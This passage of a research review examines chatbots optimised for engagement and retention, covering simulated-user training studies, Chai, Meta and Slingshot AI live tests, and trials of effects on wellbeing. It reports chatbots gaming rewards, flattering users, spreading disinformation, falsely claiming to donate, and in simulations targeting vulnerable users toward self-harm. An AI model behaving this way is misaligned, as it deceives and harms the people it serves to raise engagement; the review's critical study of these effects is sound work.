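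Other researchers define engagement in ways that needn't involve longer conversations. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a person seeking emotional support as engaged if she has expressed all her negative thoughts and feelings by the end of the conversation. When the chatbot asks someone for a charitable donation, her engagement is proportional to the amount she gives, up to $2. At each turn the chatbot drafts three replies and a simulated user answers each, so the conversations branch until they end. The system traces the outcomes back to the replies that led to them, and training favours the more successful reply in each pair.

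In 128 test conversations with simulated users, training raised the share who had expressed everything from 64% to 80% and the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29, while the number of turns barely changed. These figures are better evidence that training can raise a chosen measure than that it benefits users. In one preferred reply, the chatbot says it will probably donate $2 itself, which presumably isn't true. Five real people who used the support chatbots for a week rated their willingness to continue at 7.6 out of 10 with the trained version and 7 with the original, but these ratings come from only 19 conversations. According to the main text, three research assistants who compared the two versions preferred the trained one, but a table in the appendix shows higher scores for the original, perhaps because somebody swapped the labels.

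Engagement can also mean winning a contest for attention. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models that wrote social media posts about news stories. Simulated readers with 20 different personalities chose between pairs of posts, and the researchers trained the models on the winning posts and the readers' comments. The trained version of Alibaba's Qwen beat the original in 57.5% of contests, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% (the 188.6% increase reported in the abstract). One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the source article gave it as at least 78. Across all the settings, which also included sales pitches and election campaigns, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Meta's Llama on social media, which also became more popular but whose share of disinformation fell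 from 7.8% to 5.5%, showing that the same target can have opposite side effects in two models.

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) compared targets on real people by putting a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for twelve days. The robot could change only how it spoke, choosing among three speeds and two levels of detail, and it learned from about 480 encounters for each target. When the target was a high user rating, it spoke at normal speed and in detail half of the time. It used fast, detailed speech in 2% of encounters when the target was a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and in 25% when the target was at least two turns of conversation. The targets ran on different floors or at different times, so differences between the crowds may have affected the comparison. Slow, concise speech also did just as well on the two-turn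 target as fast, detailed speech, so no single style was clearly best for that target.

### Are simulated users too easy to game?

Assistant models tend to be cooperative and agreeable, and they may stay that way when they play users. If so, a chatbot trained with them could learn to exploit weaknesses that real people don't have. The best test of this objection is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of one assistant to be more helpful and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was a model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

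Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score against that same user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Its score against the more realistic user, which was trained on real messages, rose only from 60.9 to 72.9. When real people compared it with the original assistant on writing tasks, they preferred it 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user beat the original in 58.1% of comparisons. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant improvement.

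More capable assistants don't necessarily make better simulated users. *OdysSim* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the weakest imitators of real customers in retail and airline conversations. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent's reward keeps rising during training while its performance with a different simulated user peaks and then falls. Making the simulated user's behaviour more varied reduced the problem. Training the simulated user on human conversations also seems to help. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents that practised with a user trained this way did better with all nine new user models than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. Those nine were still models, however, and Suh and colleagues' results show that success with simulated users can be a poor guide to success with people.

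This weakens the findings of Williams and colleagues, who simulated users with the less realistic kind of role-playing model. The main defence of the findings is that they don't depend on most real users behaving like the simulated ones. The 2% result requires only that a few people reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise those people.

They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on the judgements of real people taught models to convince them that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to game than rater feedback, because a chatbot can adapt to a user but usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. El and Zou tested one of their simulated gains on people, who chose the trained model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). El and Zou didn't establish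 that false claims were the reason.

Nie and colleagues found similar problems in commercial data when they trained models to predict whether users of Meta's chatbots would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the models' scores favoured flattery, a problem OpenAI had also found in ChatGPT. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, which gave long answers an advantage over them. Meta's team decided to use the predictions only as additional scores for ranking replies, not as a direct training reward.

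The evidence from real people therefore supports the milder findings, such as flattery and false confidence. Only simulations have shown a chatbot picking out a vulnerable minority and encouraging them to harm themselves. Real feedback may be too sparse for a chatbot to learn this quickly, since Jaques and colleagues found that people voted too rarely for votes to be a good training signal. But a large company collects a lot of votes. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 2% of them are with vulnerable users, and one in a hundred gets a vote, those users cast 200 votes a day, or 73,000 a year.

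### Simulating return

None of these experiments rewarded a chatbot for bringing users back. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of a conversation, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two steps did, and even ten steps are too few to include a return the next day. Designers of recommender systems have already defined this kind of reward formally. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which concerns recommendations of "Pins" (image posts), defines the ideal reward as 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period and 0 otherwise. No published chatbot experiment appears to use this reward with simulated users.

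A simulated user would have to decide on a given day whether to reopen the app or do something else. Current simulated users would probably make this decision badly. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares human and simulated conversations with chatbots and finds that simulated users flatter more and seek a relationship more from the start. They might therefore come back to almost any chatbot. In the human conversations, the user's and the chatbot's flattery reinforced each other, but in the simulated ones, the chatbot flattered less after the user had begun to flatter more. A simulation could therefore overstate how readily people return to a companion chatbot at first and miss how an attachment builds up. Training simulated users on records of when real people came back might correct some of this, but the companies that hold such records can also test whether their actual users return.

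## Companies' live experiments on chatbots tuned for return

Chai, Meta and the start-up Slingshot AI have each published experiments in which they tried to make a chatbot that people would use more. All three randomly assigned real users to different versions, so a clear difference in use almost certainly comes from the version. But the companies chose what to measure and publish, so failed attempts are probably underrepresented in their papers.

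### Keeping users talking

Chai's experiments, published in 2023, used models that are tiny by current standards. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which the company had tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. After that tuning, the optimisation target affected the chatbot's replies only through the reward model that chose among its drafts.

To train this reward model, Irvine and colleagues labelled millions of replies as engaging or not, based on what users did next. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages. This rule is crude because, in a conversation of ten exchanges, it labels the first eight replies as engaging and the last two as not engaging, even if the user left because the chatbot had sensibly said good night. Another rule counted a reply as engaging if the user did not press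 a button to get a different one. A combined rule required both conditions.

Chai assigned a separate group of new users to each of the three resulting reward models, assigned another group to the chatbot without a reward model, and followed everyone for thirty days. Its retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 users. The table compares each reward model with the chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Return on day 30 |
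|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The comparison of targets is unusually clean because the chatbot, the app and the month were the same and only the labels differed. If 90 of 1,000 new users would normally be active on day 30, rewarding continued conversation would raise that to about 101, and the combined rule would raise it to about 117. The lead over the control group also grew during the month, so it wasn't a novelty effect that wore off after a few days.

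Requests for a different reply fell by 8 or 9% in all three groups, including the one whose reward model didn't use them, so fewer bad replies don't explain why people came back. The labels must have captured something else that affects whether people return, but Irvine and colleagues don't identify it.

The version that avoided unwanted replies increased user return twice as much as the version that kept people talking. But it lengthened conversations by only 3.6%, so it would probably have failed Chai's usual screening by conversation length.

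In one of Chai's tests, adding a reward model lengthened conversations by 37%, while switching the chatbot to a rival version of GPT-J lengthened them by 16%. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues say that conversation length rose by up to 70% and that this "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention. In their results, however, the 30% gain came with conversations that were 17% longer, and the largest increase in length in their text and tables is 54%, which includes the effect of switching chatbots. The paper also still has the letter X in several places where a number should be, so it's best to rely on the thirty-day comparison and treat the rest as rough.

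Irvine and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were glad to have talked for longer or come back.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Chai's continuation rule trains a reward model to score goodbyes as failures. Meta got the opposite result when it trained its general assistant, Meta AI, to win users' approval. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its score, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the assistant.

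They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. That is equivalent to a return rate of about 42% instead of 40%. But users heart only about one reply in a thousand, so a difference of ten percentage points is about 100 times the overall rate.

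Meta tested three versions of a chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means that 100,000 replies received about 128 hearts instead of 100. Even if the whole correlation between hearts and return were causal, this would raise the odds of return by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report whether retention changed in the test. They also calculated their margins of error as if every prompt came from a different person, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the 9.7% figure is less certain than it appears.

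After training on hearts, replies became more cheerful without getting longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model learned to say goodbye even when there had been no warm conversation.

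A company that wanted longer sessions would try to correct this behaviour, so it is a counterexample to the idea that any reward based on users' reactions makes a chatbot try to prolong conversations. But it doesn't show that hearts are a safe target. Helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

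### More days and more use per user

Meta's character chatbots, which run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, went through fifteen versions. The company tested the first seven mainly in-house, launched the product publicly in July 2024, and deployed eight more versions by the following spring. Nie and colleagues also experimented with predicting heart reactions, but they relied mainly on paid reviewers to judge replies.

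Each cycle starts with conversations from the current version of the chatbot. Engineers filter them for privacy and safety, then select a varied sample in which no character supplies more than 3%. Annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and pick the more engaging one. Engineers train a reward model to predict these choices and use it to train the next version, first on the highest-scoring replies and then through reinforcement learning. Candidates that pass offline checks go into a week-long A/B test.

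The main training reward is therefore what an annotator finds engaging, and Meta considers users' behaviour mainly later, when deciding what to release. Annotators' preferences are hard to predict. On pairs of responses where three annotators had agreed, the type of reward model that guided training picked their favourite 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that hadn't been trained on such choices. Because these predictions were unreliable, Meta needed the live tests to find out whether each version made people use the product more.

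Those tests measured breadth and depth. The formula for breadth is:

Breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ days in the test)

A person who opens a chat on three days out of seven contributes 3/7, and one who never does contributes zero. The formula for depth is:

Depth = total use ÷ number of users with any use

Depth can rise because people leave. Suppose 40 active users send 2,000 messages in a week, an average of 50 each. A new version drives away ten users who sent ten messages each, and nobody else changes their behaviour. The remaining 30 users send 1,900 messages, an average of about 63 each, so depth rises by 27%. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

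The table shows the changes that Nie and colleagues measured for the eight versions after the launch, with approximate 95% margins.

| Version | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 |
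| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Seven did raise each measure, but version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth, so six improved both. Only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. If each version simply built on the one before, the eight results multiply to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. The process increased use per active user much more than it increased the number of days people came back.

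Version 12 failed because Meta had optimised too hard for its own reward model. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time on the reward score for users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on the score for internal conversations. The training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that were rare in the reward model's training data. Nie and colleagues concluded that a new version should win no more than 65% of such comparisons, and ideally about 60%.

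Their own figures don't support that limit very well. Version 14 won 68.1% on the score for users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 won 66.5% and also succeeded. Version 12 differed in that its two scores disagreed sharply. Such disagreement may be a better warning sign, although one failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

The share of the chatbots' replies that another language model classified as positive in sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share with a preachy tone fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. About half of the rise in positive replies came before the public launch, when Meta relied mainly on annotators, so the rise partly reflects their taste. Replies with lists more than tripled and emojis became rarer, according to the figures in the appendix, although Meta's text describes a surge in emojis.

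Some changes had little to do with the target. In one experiment, engineers hid emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied and exaggerated the style of earlier messages. With the same starting model, training on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot instead of older versions raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

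Letting users request images in version 9 also raised breadth, by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10, the chatbot could send images without being asked, for example while describing a place in a story. Nie and colleagues say these images were the main reason breadth rose a further 2.1%, but version 10 included other improvements and they give no separate figure for the images.

Some of the gains may well have benefited users. The rate at which the chatbot wrongly refused harmless requests fell by more than half after the launch. Repeated refusals give people a good reason to leave, so reducing them would increase both use and satisfaction. Unrequested images are harder to judge, because an image could be a pleasant addition to a story or a way to hold the attention of somebody who was about to stop. Both would count equally in Meta's launch metrics. The company says the product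 is for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but its published measures cover engagement, safety and how well characters follow their instructions.

### Next-day return in a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for people who want mental-health support. In *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, the company contrasted Ash with assistants that tell users what they want to hear, and said its clinical team had taught Ash when to end a conversation. Its president, Neil Parikh, said in Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025), "We don't want to build your best friend or your companion."

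*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company later tuned Ash for next-day return, or D1 retention. This aim is compatible with ending a session early, because the user can still return the next day. But D1 retention counts a user who needed only one conversation as a loss.

Slingshot AI changed only Ash's system prompt. In each cycle, a group of AI agents analysed recent conversations, looked for behaviour that seemed to affect return, and wrote new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed every prompt before users saw it. The company then tested one to three of them alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours, long enough to record who came back the next day. It adopted the new prompt with the highest D1 retention if that prompt beat the current one. Prompts that did worse on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy could not be adopted. Each run of the agents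 cost about $66 and took an hour, so nearly all of each cycle was spent waiting for users to return.

| Cycle | Change adopted | Measured gain in D1 retention | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial prompt from the agents | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | First-session depth pacing | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | None | – | – |
| 4 | Depth pacing and jargon ban | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.1% | 2.6% |
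| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 7 | Vary moves across turns | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| All | | 29.4% | 13.2% |

The two totals differ because of the winner's curse. If a company tests three new prompts that are all exactly as good as the old one, noise in the results will probably make at least one of them look a few per cent better. If the company adopts that prompt and records the difference as an improvement, the recorded gain is due to chance. Over eight cycles, these chance gains add up to an impressive total.

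Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each result towards the average effect of all 19 prompts they had tested, which was 1.02%. The pull is stronger when a test is noisier:

Corrected gain = 1.02 + *b* × (measured gain − 1.02), where *b* = 1.88² ÷ (1.88² + *s*²)

Here 1.88 is their estimate of how much the prompts' true effects vary, in percentage points, and *s* is the standard error of the test. In cycle 8 the standard error was 3.07, so *b* was 0.27. Only about a quarter of the measured gain above the average counts, which reduces 6.5% to 2.5%. The test in cycle 1 was so noisy that only an eighth counts.

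The corrected total of 13.2% has a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. If 400 of 1,000 new users would have returned the next day under the old prompt, about 453 would return under the new one. A separate simulation of the selection process gave a total of 11.1%, which suggests the correction is about right. Only cycles 5 and 8 were convincing on their own. The same inflation may affect Meta's results if the company tested several candidates for a release and reported the winner's figures.

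A remaining weakness is that nobody stayed on the original prompt, so the total gain comes from multiplying eight short comparisons. If a new prompt brought people back mainly because it felt fresh, and the effect faded within weeks, each cycle would show a gain over a stale prompt. The total would then keep growing while actual retention stayed flat. Retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the period, but Zhu and colleagues rightly don't treat this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways too.

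### What Ash's prompt learned

The published excerpts from Ash's final prompt instruct it to let the user decide how deep a conversation goes, give practical advice when the user wants it, and drop a subject when asked. If a user complains that his dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that he really fears losing control of his life. One might expect a prompt tuned for return to be much less restrained, for example by telling the chatbot to end every reply with a question or a hint at something to discuss tomorrow.

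Users who came for help with a dog would presumably approve of this. But Zhu and colleagues selected the excerpts, which don't explain every change in the table. "Active identity construction" had the largest measured gain, and it could mean several things in a mental-health chatbot, not all of them equally welcome.

The most encouraging result came from "Honest over agreeable", which raised D1 retention by 5.1% as measured and 2.6% after correction, with a 98% chance of being better than the prompt it replaced. This change was meant to make Ash less agreeable, and it brought more people back, whereas OpenAI's experience in April 2025 and the training experiments with simulated ratings both suggest that users reward flattery. Perhaps people who seek help with their mental health notice and dislike empty agreement sooner than people who want praise for their writing. Zhu and colleagues don't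 give the exact wording of the change, so it's hard to say how well the result would apply to other products.

In cycle 4, the company's rule barred a prompt called "Conversational brevity". Its effect on retention was acceptable, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% under the current prompt. A check for safety violations alone would have let it through, because it had fewer of those (0.010% of messages, compared with 0.018%). The sycophancy may have risen because short replies leave less room for anything except agreement. Across the eight cycles, sycophancy in the adopted prompts stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%, so the rule seems to have prevented a gradual increase as well as one bad release.

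### Why Slingshot AI chose retention

Zhu and colleagues give several reasons for not using a clinical measure such as the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. An app logs return visits automatically, while a questionnaire takes users' time and many people stop answering. Symptoms also change too slowly for a two-day test. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people who used Ash more also improved more on the PHQ-9, and they call retention "an adequate proxy". They add that enough people have to come back before anyone can measure a longer-term effect on their health.

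The practical reasons are sound. A company that waited two months for each result would have tested one change in the time Slingshot AI tested eight, and users who leave after a day can't benefit from a course of support.

The argument from the earlier study is weaker. People who are getting better may keep using Ash because it is helping, or because they now have the energy to. Either way, the correlation shows who improved under the prompts used at the time, not whether a new prompt that brings more people back will help more of them get better. The extra people may return for the distinctive writing voice. The clinical data in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) and Van Swearingen and Hull's *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) have the same limitation, because they relate engagement to outcomes without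 comparing these prompts. Zhu and colleagues accept part of this criticism, calling D1 retention a convenient stand-in for the outcomes they ultimately care about.

### From return to benefit

Companies can clearly increase return by choosing what to reward. It is less clear how much the choice of target matters, because most of these tests compared a new version with an old one that had the same target. Eight rounds of selecting for retention produced Ash's 13% gain, but selecting for another target, such as clinicians' ratings, might have brought back fewer people, the same number, or more. Chai compared targets directly, and the choice made a large difference even though none of its reward models predicted return itself.

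The tests also can't show why people return. Somebody who tries Ash on Monday and opens it again on Tuesday has hardly had time to form a habit, so a gain in D1 retention probably reflects a better first impression, which may or may not be accurate. Chai's thirty days are long enough for people to develop a habit or attachment, but also to find out whether the chatbot is any good. In the Kleinberg model, a user who expects to gain from a visit comes back even if she is wrong, and the figures from Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI don't measure whether that expectation is correct.

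The companies had already assigned users to versions at random, which is the hard part of a good study of benefit. To measure benefit, they would have needed to ask both groups the same questions some weeks later. If scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which run from 0 to 27, have a standard deviation of five points, a company would need about 1,600 completed questionnaires per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. If one user in five answered, that would mean 8,000 users per version, fewer than Chai put in each of its retention groups.

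Slingshot AI could not practically do this for every prompt, but it could compare the original prompt with the version produced after eight cycles. That would require keeping some users on the original, but the company's policy forbids leaving people on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. The live evidence that the original is worse is mainly retention figures, so following the policy means assuming what the comparison would test.

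Missing answers would also complicate the comparison. People who feel worse may be the most likely to stop using an app and ignore its surveys. If the new prompt keeps some of them using the app, they will fill in the questionnaire, while similar people on the old prompt will be missing from the data. The version that helps more could then have the worse average score, unless the company also got answers from the people who had left.

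## Trials and usage records on what repeated use does to people

Academic researchers have done some of the follow-up that Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI did not do. They randomly assigned people to different chatbots and then asked about their loneliness, mood or judgement. But most of these trials also told people how often to talk, so they provide little evidence about who would have come back unprompted. Usage records and surveys cover people who use chatbots as much as they like, which makes it hard to separate a chatbot's effects from people's reasons for using it.

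### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They discussed anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

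By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

People who spent more minutes a day with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for their starting scores. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, people chose how long to chat (from about one minute a day to nearly 28), so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have talked more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. The trial also first measured dependence and problematic use after the first week of chatting, so it would have missed any dependence that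 developed within days.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot with an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text, and this changed how much they used it. Use averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. After adjustment for minutes of use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The differences in loneliness were at most 0.04 on a four-point scale, and starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

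Even these small differences are hard to interpret because the adjustment partly undoes the randomisation. If the engaging voice gets mildly curious people to talk for six minutes, while only lonely people type for that long, comparing six-minute users across the two groups would make the voice look good for loneliness even if it had no effect. The main models don't compare outcomes for everyone assigned to the engaging voice with outcomes for everyone assigned to text. A company choosing between the two would want that comparison because it includes any effect of the extra minutes.

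### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's manner more precisely. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this "steering vector" made the model joke, claim to have feelings and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They made five versions of the model, with the vector's strength ranging from −1 to +1.

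In the main trial, 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

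The trial separates liking a chatbot from wanting more of it. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six differences are in points on 0–100 scales, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
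| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first conversation and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. About half of this narrowing came from people finding the formal versions more engaging over time. Sadness at the end of conversations also grew, and faster with the warm versions, but most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

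Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", meaning that they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fitted this description. That implies that roughly a fifth of people given relationship-avoiding versions fitted it too, so the label shouldn't be read as a diagnosis. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, but this share didn't differ clearly on average between the two kinds of version.

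The health estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a small average effect after a month. Warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than formal ones immediately after a conversation, but this difference also faded.

A company that tuned its chatbot's warmth for engagement ratings would get the highest ratings at a strength of about 0.5, because people found the warmest version less appealing. Attachment and the desire for future AI companionship also peaked there. The company would therefore increase people's wish to return without improving their health, and a test lasting a day or two would overstate how much they would keep enjoying the product. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

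However, participants talked on a set schedule, so the trial measured their sadness and intentions but not whether they would return by choice. People often fail to act on their intentions, and someone who wants AI companionship in general may not return to a particular product.

### Agreement and the wish to return

Agreeing with users also makes them want to come back. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that an online forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

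The table shows the effect of the sycophantic reply on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, human-like or machine-like style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as coming from an AI or a person (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
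| Real conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them as better. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

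These results are the most direct evidence of a conflict between what brings people back and what benefits them, because the same random assignment moved the two in opposite directions. But the experiments had no neutral version. In the live chat, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second may have put people off as much as the first attracted them, so a company that replaced flattery with tactful honesty might lose fewer users than these figures suggest.

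The live chat also had no independent verdict on who was at fault, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them feeling less need to apologise would have been reasonable. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of bad judgement, although users of an online forum decided who was at fault.

### Records from mental-health apps

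Chatbots built for therapy have had more encouraging results. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports on a Dartmouth trial of Therabot. For 30 days, the treatment group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and then they kept access without prompts for another four weeks. The trial suggests that repeated use of the right product can help, but because of the prompts, it doesn't show much about what happens when people decide for themselves whether to use one.

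The largest published records of voluntary use in mental health come from Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted users by behaviour. About 52% dropped out early, 25% were weekly users, 17% had a "concentrated" pattern, 4% were intensive users and 1.6% were power users.

Only 298 of these people, about three in every thousand, completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire at the start and three weeks later. Their scores improved by about half a standard deviation, and heavier users improved more. There was no comparison group. People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, so many would probably have improved without Ash.

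To cover more people, Wolfe and colleagues used a language model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from conversations. Among 23,813 users, power users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and early dropouts by 0.13. Zhu and colleagues rely on this link between use and improvement when they defend retention as a proxy. But Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, since different outcomes were linked to different aspects of use.

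The estimated scores cover people who ignore questionnaires, but not people who have stopped talking to Ash. If an early dropout's last conversation was on day four and a power user's was in week three, the power user had five times as long to recover naturally. Some of the difference between 0.13 and 0.54 might then come from the extra time, even if Ash had the same effect on both.

Missing questionnaires can also distort results. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people whose depression didn't improve stopped answering the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, sooner than those who got better, so averages of the remaining answers overstated the improvement. All 1,284 participants in Van Swearingen and Hull's study of Ash had completed a survey in the fourth week,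 so the study leaves out everybody who had lost interest by then.

*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active Ash users with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better mental and physical health, better management of chronic conditions and better functioning at work. The paper states that these results can't be interpreted causally, but treats their consistency across such different outcomes as a hopeful sign. The consistency could just as easily reflect existing differences between the two groups, since people who follow through on signing up for an app may also be better at taking their medication and turning up for work.

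A study of Mental, an app aimed mainly at men, shows how much retention figures depend on the measure of use. In *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) studied 5,082 paying users and found that 92.6% of sessions were followed by another. Each user has only one last session, so anyone with twelve sessions contributes eleven returns. With an average of 11.8 sessions per user, the figure could hardly have been lower. By contrast, 69.4% of users came back after their first session. More satisfied users were more likely to return, but the study didn't measure whether they got better.

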